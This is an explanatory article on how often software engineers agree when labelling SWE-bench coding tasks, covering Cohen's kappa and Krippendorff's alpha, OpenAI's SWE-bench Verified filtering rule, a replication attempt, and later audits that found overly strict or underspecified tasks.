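# How far software engineers agree when they label coding tasks and review model-written code

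## What engineers are asked to judge, and how agreement is measured

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write software. Computers do most of the marking by running the model's code and checking the result. People, usually software engineers, decide which tasks belong in the set and judge what running the code cannot settle, such as whether a change is good enough to go into a real product. If two engineers reach different conclusions about the same task or code, a claim that rests on one engineer's opinion is weaker than it looks. Several research groups have therefore given the same material to more than one engineer and counted how often their answers match.

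### The parts of a task

Much of this work concerns SWE-bench and its descendants. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks drawn from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code and discuss changes to it. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a feature. A developer submitted a pull request (PR), a proposed change to the project's code, that resolved the issue. A maintainer, a developer with authority to accept changes, then merged it. The human-written fix in that PR is the gold patch. The same PR also contained tests, short programs that run part of the code and check the result.

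Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 PRs and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran each PR's tests before and after applying the gold patch, and discarded any PR in which no test went from failing to passing. Tests that go from failing to passing, called FAIL_TO_PASS tests, check whether the reported problem is fixed. PASS_TO_PASS tests, which pass both before and after the fix, detect whether a change breaks something else.

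The model receives the issue and the repository, which contains all the project's files as they stood before the fix. It does not see the tests, so they are called hidden tests. It edits the files, and the task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has about 438,000 lines in some 3,000 files. The gold patch changes about 33 lines on average. A median of 51 tests per task check that earlier behaviour still works. In 60 percent of the tasks, only one FAIL_TO_PASS test checks whether the model fixed the reported problem.

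OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents one task as a good example. A user of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, reported that a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the answer.

One flawed task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a method accepts a setting named "copy" but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. A programmer might reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will be removed in a later version) with the exact wording the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. The model isn't given that discussion, and OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve. The task is underspecified because its text omits information needed to pass, and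 its test is overly strict because it rejects correct solutions over a detail the issue never stated.

Tests can also let wrong code through. Before language models wrote much code, researchers built repair tools that searched for any change that would make failing tests pass. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018) describes how such tools produced patches that passed every available test but were still incorrect. One of the tools, Kali, deletes statements that look suspicious. Of the 17 Kali patches in the paper's sample, researchers had earlier labelled 14 incorrect and one correct, and left two undecided.

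### Where tests stop and judgement begins

Someone has to read the task or the code to judge what the tests don't determine. Researchers have asked engineers four different questions, and high agreement on one is no reason to expect high agreement on another.

When engineers judge whether a benchmark task is fair, they see no model-written code. OpenAI asked its annotators to rate, on separate scales from 0 to 3, how well the issue specifies what a solver must do and whether the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would reject valid solutions. Labels of 0 and 1 meant a minor problem or none, and labels of 2 and 3 meant a problem severe enough to discard the task. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) reuses the scale and summarises its middle labels for issue clarity. A 1 means that some details are missing but an experienced developer can infer a sensible solution, and a 2 means that the description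 is vague and allows several interpretations. Two engineers can notice the same gap in an issue and still give it different labels, one a 1 and the other a 2, because they disagree about how much an experienced developer could infer.

To assess whether machine-generated fixes were correct, Le and colleagues asked professional developers, "Is the generated patch semantically equivalent to the correct patch?", meaning whether it behaves the same way as the human fix. The developers could answer yes, no or "I don't know", and they had the human fix, the source files and the failing tests in front of them. Equivalence to the human fix is a narrower standard than correctness. An issue often leaves some behaviour open, and Jimenez and colleagues expressly allow for solutions that deviate from the reference. A patch can therefore fix the bug but differ from the human fix on some input that nobody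 specified. An engineer who takes the question literally will answer no for such a patch, while a colleague who mainly wants to know whether the bug is gone will answer yes.

Maintainers are the best people to ask whether they would merge a change, because they have to maintain the code afterwards. Their answer depends on whether the code is correct and readable, follows the project's conventions, and changes only what it needs to. Two maintainers may agree on everything the code does and still disagree on whether to accept it.

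Some tasks ask engineers which of two working versions of code they prefer. This is easier in one way, because the engineer only has to rank the versions and needs no absolute standard, but no outside fact settles who is right. Oliva and colleagues cite earlier research by Börstler and others in which developers disagreed about what quality code is.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same label. If two engineers label 100 tasks and their labels match on 92, raw agreement is 0.92. With three or more raters, the usual method is to compare every pair and average the results. If two of three engineers call a task fine and one calls it broken, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that task is one third. When three people choose between two labels, at least two must agree, so the average cannot fall below one third.

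Raters also match by chance. Two raters who choose between two labels by flipping coins will match half the time, and more often when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives the example of two raters who each assign labels at random, using one 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. They match on 90.5 percent of items.

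Cohen's kappa is a measure for two raters that takes out the matches one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the rate at which one rater uses the label times the rate at which the other does. The numerator of kappa is the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

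Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and handles missing labels. It pools everyone's labels to estimate chance agreement, whereas kappa uses a separate rate for each person. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that a 0 against a 3 counts for more than a 1 against a 2, and the choice of weights changes the result. In a small worked example from Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same, 0.815 if the labels are ranks and 0.849 if they are evenly spaced numbers. Oliva and colleagues collapsed their 0 to 3 scale into two labels before computing alpha, since only the line between 1 and 2 decides whether a task stays in the benchmark. This makes a 1 against a 2 a complete disagreement and a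 0 against a 1 no disagreement.

These measures all assume that the raters worked independently. Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, rule out data from raters who discussed their labels or settled them by majority vote, because the agreement then partly reflects the discussion.

Researchers usually read the result against a cut-off. Krippendorff's own is the stricter one: 0.80 or above counts as good reliability, and values from 0.667 to 0.80 permit only tentative conclusions. Landis and Koch proposed a more generous set of bands in 1977, which Le and colleagues used:

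| Value | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| below 0 | poor |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect |

A value of 0.70 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "moderate" on Oliva and colleagues' scale, and barely usable by Krippendorff's standard. These thresholds are conventions, and nobody derived them from the consequences of a wrong label in a coding benchmark. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art" and note that Krippendorff later called 0.80 a pretty low standard.

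### When one label is rare

Suppose that two engineers, A and B, label 100 tasks as "fine" or "broken" and disagree on 8 of them, with the disagreements split evenly. The rest of the table can look very different:

| | Few broken tasks | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "fine" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "broken" | 2 | 46 |
| Only A says "broken" | 4 | 4 |
| Only B says "broken" | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
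| Expected agreement (for kappa) | 0.887 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |

When few tasks are broken, each engineer labels 94 tasks "fine" and 6 "broken". Expected agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. When the two kinds of task are equally common, each engineer uses each label 50 times, so expected agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. The engineers disagree on 8 of the 100 tasks in both cases, but Landis and Koch's scale rates their agreement "fair" in the first and "almost perfect" in the second.

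Alpha behaves the same way. For two raters and two labels Krippendorff gives a short form:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the number of labels given (200 in the example), d is the number of tasks with a mismatch (8), and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of times each label occurs. With 188 "fine" and 12 "broken" labels, alpha is 1 − (199 × 8) / (188 × 12), which is again about 0.29. With 100 of each label and the same 8 mismatches, alpha is 0.84.

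Oliva and colleagues chose alpha because, they wrote, kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, while alpha accommodates the imbalance. The arithmetic above shows that alpha has the same problem. Artstein and Poesio also show that, for plain categories, alpha is nearly identical to Scott's pi, an older coefficient with the same form as kappa. The problem occurs in real data too. In *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, Torsiello, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) had three trained students check goats for uneven udders. In a group of 44 animals, raw agreement was 86 or 80 percent, depending on how one counts it for three raters, yet alpha and every version of kappa fell between −0.07 and −0.03. For coding tasks, Oliva and colleagues calculated alphas between roughly 0.2 and 0.4 from OpenAI's annotations. How much the imbalance lowered those values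 depends on how rare the severe labels were.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) records a growing number of complaints since 2013 about "paradoxes" in both coefficients. Torsiello and colleagues recommend alternatives, including the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which bases expected agreement on the number of available labels, regardless of how often the raters used each one. With two labels, expected agreement is always 0.50, so the coefficient is 0.84 for both columns of the table. Gwet's AC1, which they also recommend, gave 0.84 for the 44 goats. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, AC1 is very close to raw agreement when all the matches fall under one label, so it is of little use in that case to readers who don't trust raw agreement.

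Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa values. They treat reliability as the ability to tell the categories apart. When nearly everything belongs in one category, raters can agree on most items by using that label throughout, so the test is whether they pick out the same rare items. In the column with few broken tasks, each engineer flagged six, but both flagged only two of the same tasks, an overlap of one third. Artstein and Poesio show that kappa stays close to this overlap whenever the label is rare.

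For labels that decide which tasks to discard from a benchmark, the argument for kappa is better. An engineer who approved all 100 tasks without reading them would have matched either colleague on 94 of them. A coefficient of 0.84 would also hide that A and B mostly wanted to discard different tasks. Raw agreement is still useful because, unlike kappa, it shows how often a second engineer would overturn the first engineer's verdict on a randomly chosen task, which here is 8 times in 100.

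A low kappa on a rare label is also fragile, because a single task can change it noticeably. If A and B had agreed on three broken tasks instead of two, and on 89 fine ones instead of 90, kappa would have been 0.39, about 0.1 higher. The choice between kappa and alpha hardly matters by comparison. If all eight disagreements were tasks that one engineer flagged and the other passed, so that one flagged ten and the other two, kappa would be 0.31 and alpha would stay at 0.29. Readers can work this out only if a study prints the full table of counts.

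### Agreement and accuracy

Engineers agree when they give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Artstein and Poesio treat agreement as a precondition for accuracy but warn that it is no guarantee, since two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If 10 of the 90 tasks that A and B both called fine have an overly strict test that neither noticed, raw agreement is still 0.92 and kappa is still 0.29. Such shared mistakes are plausible here because annotators see the gold patch when they rate the tests, and a choice that its author made arbitrarily may look like the obvious one to everyone who has just read it.

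Disagreement sets an upper limit on accuracy. If a question has one right answer and two possible labels, every mismatch contains exactly one error. Eight mismatches mean at least eight wrong labels out of 200, so the two engineers cannot be more than 96 percent accurate on average. The 92 matches don't establish a minimum accuracy, because both engineers could be wrong on any of them. To measure accuracy, researchers need an independent answer, such as the known location of a bug. Le and colleagues used agreement among their developers as a stand-in for label quality, which they describe as common practice, but agreement does not measure accuracy directly.

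Sometimes there is no single right answer. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, a paper on classifying texts in the social sciences, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues question the assumption that every item has one correct label. They argue that some disagreement is valid because the text itself is ambiguous. Issue reports can be ambiguous in this way. One engineer may read the scikit-learn user's question about the "copy" setting as a bug report, while another reads it as a question about intended behaviour, and the text supports both readings. Engineers may also disagree about whether to merge a change, or which of two working versions is better, because they value different things. A majority vote still produces a label in these cases, but that label shows only which view was more popular.

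Le and colleagues list three possible reasons for low agreement: a defective rating scale, raters who need more training, and a highly subjective task. All three can produce the same kappa. To find out which one is responsible, researchers have to read the raters' stated reasons or have the same raters judge cases with known answers.

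## Repeated labelling of the same tasks: SWE-bench Verified and an attempt to replicate it

In 2024 OpenAI set out to repair SWE-bench by having 93 software developers with Python experience examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark. Three developers labelled each task separately. The result was SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks published that August. OpenAI also released the individual labels, so other researchers could count how often they matched.

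### How the annotators worked

OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and built an entrance test from them. Every prospective annotator received detailed feedback and had to pass the test. Annotators did not need to know the projects in advance, but OpenAI gave them time to familiarise themselves with each codebase.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told annotators to look over the original pull request first. They then read the issue and imagined being an experienced engineer who had the codebase and the issue text but nobody to ask. They were not to follow external links or read the discussion below the issue, since a model would have neither. After rating the issue text, they studied the gold patch and its tests, and rated whether every reasonable solution would pass the tests. Each rating needed a written explanation of at least 100 characters. Annotators also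 estimated how long the fix would take, reported any other major problem with the task, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

In shortened form, the two severity scales ran as follows:

| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | They accept all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some blanks, but a sensible interpretation exists | They accept most correct solutions but may miss unusual ones |
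| 2 | Vague, and unclear what success would look like | They may miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or check something other than the issue |

A task labelled 2 or 3 on either scale was unfit for the benchmark. For the tests, the decision depends on whether a rejected solution is unusual or perfectly reasonable, and the instructions leave that judgement to the annotator. Two engineers can therefore think of the same rejected solution and disagree about whether the task is fit. They can also both choose a 3 for opposite reasons, one because the tests are too narrow and the other because they are too broad.

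The instructions gave an example task for every label. Scikit-learn task 14520, about the ignored "copy" setting, was the example of a 2 for the issue text and a 3 for the tests. Annotators were shown these labels, so agreement on that task would be weak evidence of how they judged the others.

The order of the steps could also have affected the labels. An annotator who has just seen the fix may find a vague issue clearer than an engineer who hasn't seen it would. All three annotators of a task worked in the same order, so this effect would push their labels in the same direction, increasing agreement but making the labels less accurate.

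### From three labels to one decision

OpenAI kept the highest of the three labels on each scale, so one severe label from one annotator was enough to remove a task. A report of some other major problem was also enough.

By this rule, the annotators flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for an underspecified issue and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. Removing tasks with these or other problems cut 68.3 percent of the total and left about 539. OpenAI chose its 500 from those, keeping as many as it could that annotators expected to take more than an hour.

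At least four in five of the tasks flagged for their text were also flagged for their tests. The two flags covered 38.3 and 61.1 percent of tasks, which add up to 99.4 percent, but only 68.3 percent were removed, so at least 31.1 percent must have had both. This overlap is to be expected, because a detail missing from the issue does the most damage when a test requires it.

*SPICE*, by Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues, differs from OpenAI's account in stating that OpenAI used a moderator to resolve disagreements. For its own comparisons, the paper uses a majority vote of the three labels to avoid possible moderator bias. The released labels fit OpenAI's account better. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University reduced every label to severe or not severe and kept the tasks on which all annotators agreed. By their counts, all three annotators accepted the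 issue text of 1,049 of the 1,699 tasks. The other 650 had at least one severe label, and they make up 38.3 percent of the total, the same figure OpenAI published. For the tests, the researchers' counts match OpenAI's figure to within one task. A moderator would presumably have cleared some of the tasks on which annotators disagreed, which would have made the published shares lower.

### How often the three annotators agreed

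Bhatia and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha from the released labels, again reduced to severe or not severe. They report 0.41 for the tests. They report two values for issue clarity, 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another, without explaining the difference. All three values are far below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667.

The counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* show what lies behind these coefficients:

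| | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator gave a severe label | 1,049 | 660 |
| One or two of the three did | 589 | 718 |
| All three did | 61 | 321 |
| Raw agreement, averaged over pairs | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 or 0.21 | 0.41 |

Based on the first three rows, two annotators of the same task gave the same verdict on the issue text 77 percent of the time and on the tests 72 percent of the time. This raw agreement is slightly higher for the text, but alpha is higher for the tests.

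The reversal occurs because severe labels were rare for the issue text, which lowers alpha. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which does not depend on how often each label occurs, is 0.54 for the text and 0.44 for the tests. But the annotators seldom agreed on which issue texts were bad. Of the 650 texts that at least one annotator objected to, all three objected to only 61, or 9 percent. For the tests, the share was 31 percent.

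### What the any-flag rule does to the percentages

The 61.1 percent figure is the share of SWE-bench tasks to which at least one of three engineers objected. It doesn't measure how many tasks have unfair tests or how many a typical engineer would object to. How far it exceeds a single engineer's rate depends on how much the engineers agree.

As an illustration, each annotator could flag anywhere from about 27 percent of tasks, if the three flag them independently, to 61 percent, if they always agree. In the independent case, all three leave a task unflagged with probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.389, so about 61 percent of tasks are flagged at least once.

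For the cases in between, statisticians often use a beta-binomial model. It assumes that each task has its own probability of being flagged, high if the task has an obvious fault and low if it is clean, and that the three annotators flag it independently with that probability. The more these probabilities vary between tasks, the more strongly the flags on any one task correlate. With two labels and interchangeable annotators, alpha nearly equals this correlation, so 0.41 can be used directly in the model. If each annotator flags about 39 percent of the tasks, the model gives 61.1 percent of tasks at least one flag. A majority vote would remove about 38 percent.

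The model is a simplification, but it fits the counts well. It predicts that all three annotators would flag the tests in 18.9 percent of the 1,699 tasks, and they did so in 321, which is also 18.9 percent. For the issue text, it predicts 61 unanimous flags if the correlation is 0.24 and 51 if it is 0.21. The actual number is 61, which is slight evidence for the higher of the two published alphas.

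The choice of rule matters a great deal at this level of agreement:

| Remove a task if it has a flag from | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of three annotators (OpenAI's rule) | 38.3% | 61.1% |
| at least two (estimated from the model) | about 14% | about 38% |
| all three | 3.6% | 18.9% |

The number of annotators also affects the result, because under the any-flag rule each additional annotator can increase the number of tasks removed but not reduce it. In the model, the share of tasks flagged for their tests rises from 39 percent with one annotator to 53 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 70 percent with five, for the same set of tasks.

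By the same figures, when one annotator gave the tests a severe label, a second annotator also did so about 64 percent of the time. For the issue text, the rate was only about 38 percent, so a second engineer would have disagreed with most of the severe labels.

### Was it right to remove so many?

OpenAI knew that its rule would remove good tasks and described the filtering as probably overzealous. It said it accepted this because annotators easily miss problems and the problems themselves can be ambiguous.

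The first reason makes sense for a benchmark. Suppose each annotator notices 60 percent of the real faults and wrongly flags 15 percent of the sound tasks, independently of the others. The any-flag rule then lets through 6 percent of the faulty tasks and discards 39 percent of the sound ones, while a majority vote lets through 35 percent of the faulty tasks and discards 6 percent of the sound ones. A discarded task costs OpenAI the money it spent on labelling, but OpenAI still had more tasks left than it needed. A faulty task that stays in the benchmark can fail correct solutions from every model that attempts it.

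With ambiguity, engineers may disagree because they hold different standards rather than because some of them overlooked a problem. The rule then applies the strictest of the three annotators' standards, which depends on who was assigned the task.

The discarded tasks also involved larger changes on average. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, the gold patch changes an average of 14 lines where all three annotators accepted the tests and 78 where all three rejected them. The averages are 26 and 74 lines where they all accepted or all rejected the issue text. The pattern makes sense for tests, since large changes probably contain more details that a test could require. A benchmark built from the remaining tasks consists mostly of small fixes. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Florian Brand and Jean-Stanislas Denain (2025) of the research group Epoch AI similarly write that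 the annotation was crucial but also removed loosely scoped issues that might have been solvable with more context.

Model scores offer some indirect evidence on whether the discarded tasks were rightly removed. With the same supporting software, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original benchmark and 33.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified. If SWE-bench Verified kept about a third of the original tasks, the model must have solved roughly 8 percent of the rest. Those solutions passed the hidden tests, so at least some discarded tasks were possible. The low rate suggests that many others were not, but it would also be low if the filter had merely removed hard tasks. OpenAI checked for this by comparing tasks with similar difficulty estimates and found that scores had also risen within difficulty categories. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because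 the categories are broad and rest on the same annotators' estimates.

### Tasks that all three annotators accepted

The any-flag rule works best when annotators overlook different faults. If all three overlook the same fault, the task stays in the dataset, and their agreement makes it look sound.

For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two of the researchers checked the tasks with unanimous labels for two kinds of mistake. One was a test that requires an exact error message the issue does not give. They removed 148 (22 percent) of the 660 tasks whose tests all three annotators had accepted. A few of the removed tasks may be ones the two researchers could not agree on, but their decisions matched closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.928.

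One such task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is that certain commands print a raw error trace instead of a readable usage message when an argument is missing. The test checks the output for one particular sentence, so a solution that prints an equally readable sentence in other words fails. The annotators unanimously judged the tests adequate. Another Django task, number 15869, has the same fault. Its issue is a request to deprecate a feature, and its test checks the exact wording of the warning, but the annotators unanimously judged those tests inadequate.

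OpenAI's instructions warn annotators about this fault, in which tests rely on an error message introduced in the gold patch. Annotators who did not flag it may have missed it, or may have thought the wording could be predicted from similar messages elsewhere in the project. The second justification is weak under the rubric, because a reasonable solution can still fail the tests.

The other kind of mistake was accepting an issue that leaves essential information behind an external link. The two researchers removed 34 of the 1,049 tasks whose text all three annotators had accepted. Their example is an issue from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which asks what the values "False, 1" mean in a piece of code that appears only in a screenshot. The researchers assume that a model could not see the screenshot. That standard is open to question, because a footnote in OpenAI's instructions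 records that annotators were later told to assume that embedded images would be visible. Annotators who accepted this issue may therefore have applied the rules correctly.

Even if some of these corrections are wrong, the 148 tests show that three matching labels are weak evidence of a fair task. In 2026 OpenAI re-examined its coding evaluations with automated screening and a new round of human annotation.

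### The attempt to replicate the labelling

The 93 hired developers might have agreed so little because they had too little training or took too little care. Bhatia and colleagues partly tested this when they applied OpenAI's rubric to SWE-Gym, a collection of previously unscreened tasks in the same format.

The replication used seven annotators, all software engineering researchers with at least three years of professional development experience. Four had written the paper, and the other three were outsiders with doctorates. For a week they studied OpenAI's released labels and explanations, met daily to settle conflicts, and refined their guidelines. They also had a machine-written introduction to each project's structure and tests. Over the next seven weeks they labelled 840 tasks, with two annotators per task, and met at least once a week to discuss disagreements. The work took about 882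 person-hours in total, or slightly more than half an hour per label.

Agreement stayed low and never reached the team's alpha threshold of 0.67. The weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for issue clarity and from −0.012 to 0.39 for the tests. In the worst week, the annotators agreed about the tests no more often than they would have by chance. They had more discussion and arguably more expertise than OpenAI's annotators, but they agreed only slightly more about clarity and less about the tests.

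The team attributes the swings to familiarity with the projects. Agreement about the tests was higher in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a library that checks whether data has the right form. The team had already discussed pydantic in depth. Agreement was lowest in week 4 with SQLGlot, a tool that translates between versions of the database language SQL, about which the annotators knew little. This explanation is plausible because judging a test means imagining other ways to solve the problem, and an engineer who doesn't know the code will struggle to say which of them are reasonable.

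But two projects in two different weeks cannot establish this. The first week came right after the calibration, when the guidelines were fresh, and all the annotators later reported burnout. SQLGlot's tests may also be hard for anyone to judge. Long discussions of pydantic could have given the annotators shared habits without making their labels more accurate.

Chance also accounts for part of the variation. The team labelled an average of 120 tasks a week. If severe labels were about as common as they were for the tests in OpenAI's data, an alpha near 0.3 from 120 tasks would have a margin of error of about ±0.17. Seven weekly values would then typically span about 0.2, even if the annotators' true agreement never changed. The clarity values span 0.22, which chance alone could explain. The values for the tests span 0.40, which suggests that something changed from week to week.

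Bhatia and colleagues conclude that judging whether an issue is well specified or a test is adequate is inherently subjective, and that a small team cannot build such a dataset by hand. They then presented an automatic labeller. Their experience makes poor training a less likely cause of OpenAI's low values, since a week of calibration and seven weeks of meetings did not solve the problem. It does not establish that the judgments are inherently subjective, because a defective scale would explain the result equally well, and the team kept the same four-step scale, with the same undefined line between unusual and reasonable solutions.

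### Other benchmarks and related labels

ByteDance's *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) is the best comparison with SWE-bench Verified because it used OpenAI's guidelines with different annotators and programming languages. After an hour of training, 68 outsourced annotators labelled 2,456 tasks in seven languages, with two annotators per task. Each annotator had at least two years of experience in the relevant language. The final benchmark contains 1,632 of the tasks.

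*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* also reports that the two annotators agreed about the issue text of 2,043 tasks in this set (83 percent) and about the tests of 2,123 (86 percent). Alpha is about 0.20 for the text and 0.64 for the tests, assuming that both annotators had accepted all the tasks removed for labelling mistakes.

The value for the text is close to OpenAI's, but the value for the tests is much higher than OpenAI's 0.41 and just below Krippendorff's lower threshold. If the released labels are the ones annotators gave before comparing answers, engineers can apply the test scale with some consistency, and the SWE-Gym result reflects that team and its projects more than the question. Agreement on the text was poor in every set, so the clarity scale is the more doubtful of the two.

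Higher agreement did not eliminate mistakes that both annotators made. The two researchers removed 384 (23 percent) of the 1,665 Multi-SWE-bench tasks whose tests both annotators had accepted, almost the same share as in OpenAI's data.

Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MobileDev-Bench*, had two annotators independently examine 541 tasks from mobile apps and then settle their differences by discussion. They excluded 134 tasks, or 24.8 percent, while OpenAI excluded 68.3 percent. The gap does not show that mobile tasks are cleaner, because the more lenient annotator can prevail in a discussion but never under OpenAI's rule. Labels settled by discussion also do not show how often the two annotators first disagreed.

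For *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two researchers marked which kinds of information each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified contains, such as a summary or a pointer to the faulty file. The median kappa across the kinds of information was 0.57. The two agreed on whether there was a summary in 96.6 percent of the issues, but the kappa for that label was close to zero because nearly every issue has a summary. It seems easier to agree on what an issue says than on whether it says enough, although these issues had already passed OpenAI's screening and may be easier to read than most.

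*SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes a narrower check, in which annotators decided whether a model judge had graded code correctly. They could see the issue, the gold patch and the test-run records. In a blind check of a sample of 48 cases, a second researcher found one discrepancy. With so few cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 11 percent, which is still well below the 23 to 28 percent among OpenAI's annotators.

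### Estimates of difficulty

OpenAI's annotators also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, choosing from four time ranges. They expected 24.5 percent of the 1,699 tasks to take less than 15 minutes, 53.3 percent 15 minutes to an hour, 19.4 percent one to four hours, and 2.8 percent more than four hours. OpenAI used these estimates to choose the final 500 tasks and to compare scores at similar difficulty, but not to decide whether a task was fair.

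The best evidence on agreement comes from *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a related benchmark of tasks that involve images. Three annotators made the same kind of estimate for 100 tasks, and their Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters, was 0.78. That is nearly twice OpenAI's alpha for the tests and more than three times its alpha for clarity, even though the annotators had four categories. Their choices were also spread more evenly, with 13, 43, 38 and 6 tasks in the four categories, so rare labels lowered the coefficient less. Three annotators may also develop shared habits more easily than OpenAI's 93.

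Annotators may agree on difficulty because they all rely on the length of the gold patch, which OpenAI's annotators could see when they made their estimates. Brand and Denain report that in SWE-bench Verified the gold patch changes 5 lines on average for tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 14 lines for those of up to an hour, and 50 lines for those of one to four hours. Patch length reflects how much code someone had to write, but not how long they spent working out what to write.

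METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared some of the estimates with real working times. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it timed engineers on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had estimated that four of these would take less than 15 minutes, but only one did. Brand and Denain list the four times as 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. METR gives their average as 32.9 minutes, a geometric mean, which gives less weight to long times. The ordinary average is 46 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates reliably, and the engineers may not have known the code as well as the question assumes.

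## Later audits of tasks that had already been checked

In February 2026 OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified because the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new review of tasks that three annotators had all accepted in 2024.

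### The second look at SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task. If one of them flagged a problem, another team checked it. OpenAI does not define "consistently" or report how many engineers objected to each task.

The reviewers found material problems in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). Of all 138 tasks, 49 (35.5 percent) had overly strict tests, 26 (18.8 percent) had tests that checked for functions the issue didn't specify, and seven (5.1 percent) had miscellaneous problems. OpenAI says that at least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, but that figure includes the miscellaneous group. Without it, the share is 54.3 percent.

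One of the overly strict tasks, pylint-4551, comes from a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user asked for the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. The issue doesn't mention the name, so a solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs.

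The pull request behind the task sympy-18199 fixed three problems in a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, and the task's tests cover all three. The task text describes only one of them, that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. OpenAI reports that models often fix the described problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

An engineer can confirm both faults by comparing the issue with the tests. Under OpenAI's 2024 scale, both tasks should have failed the original screening, but none of the three annotators gave either one a severe label.

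### From 138 tasks to 500

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified. If the reviewers were right about them, this is a minimum, because nobody re-examined the other 362 tasks. Applying the 59.4 percent rate to the whole benchmark would give 297 faulty tasks, which is almost certainly far too many. Overly strict tests make models fail, so the tasks a model fails are more likely to have such tests than the rest.

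For the same reason, the audit was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. Models pass those easily, so most of them probably belong to the 362 tasks that OpenAI left out.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how strongly faults in tasks are associated with failures to solve them. They had two model judges read the issue and tests for all 500 tasks, and flagged the 117 tasks (23 percent) for which both judges thought that some reasonable correct fix would fail the tests. They flagged 85 percent of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved, and 5 percent of the tasks that at least nine in ten of those submissions had solved. If 5 percent of the 362 unreviewed tasks were faulty too, the benchmark would have about 100 faulty tasks, or 20 percent. This estimate is rough because consistent success by o3 is not the same as success by nearly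 all the best submissions.

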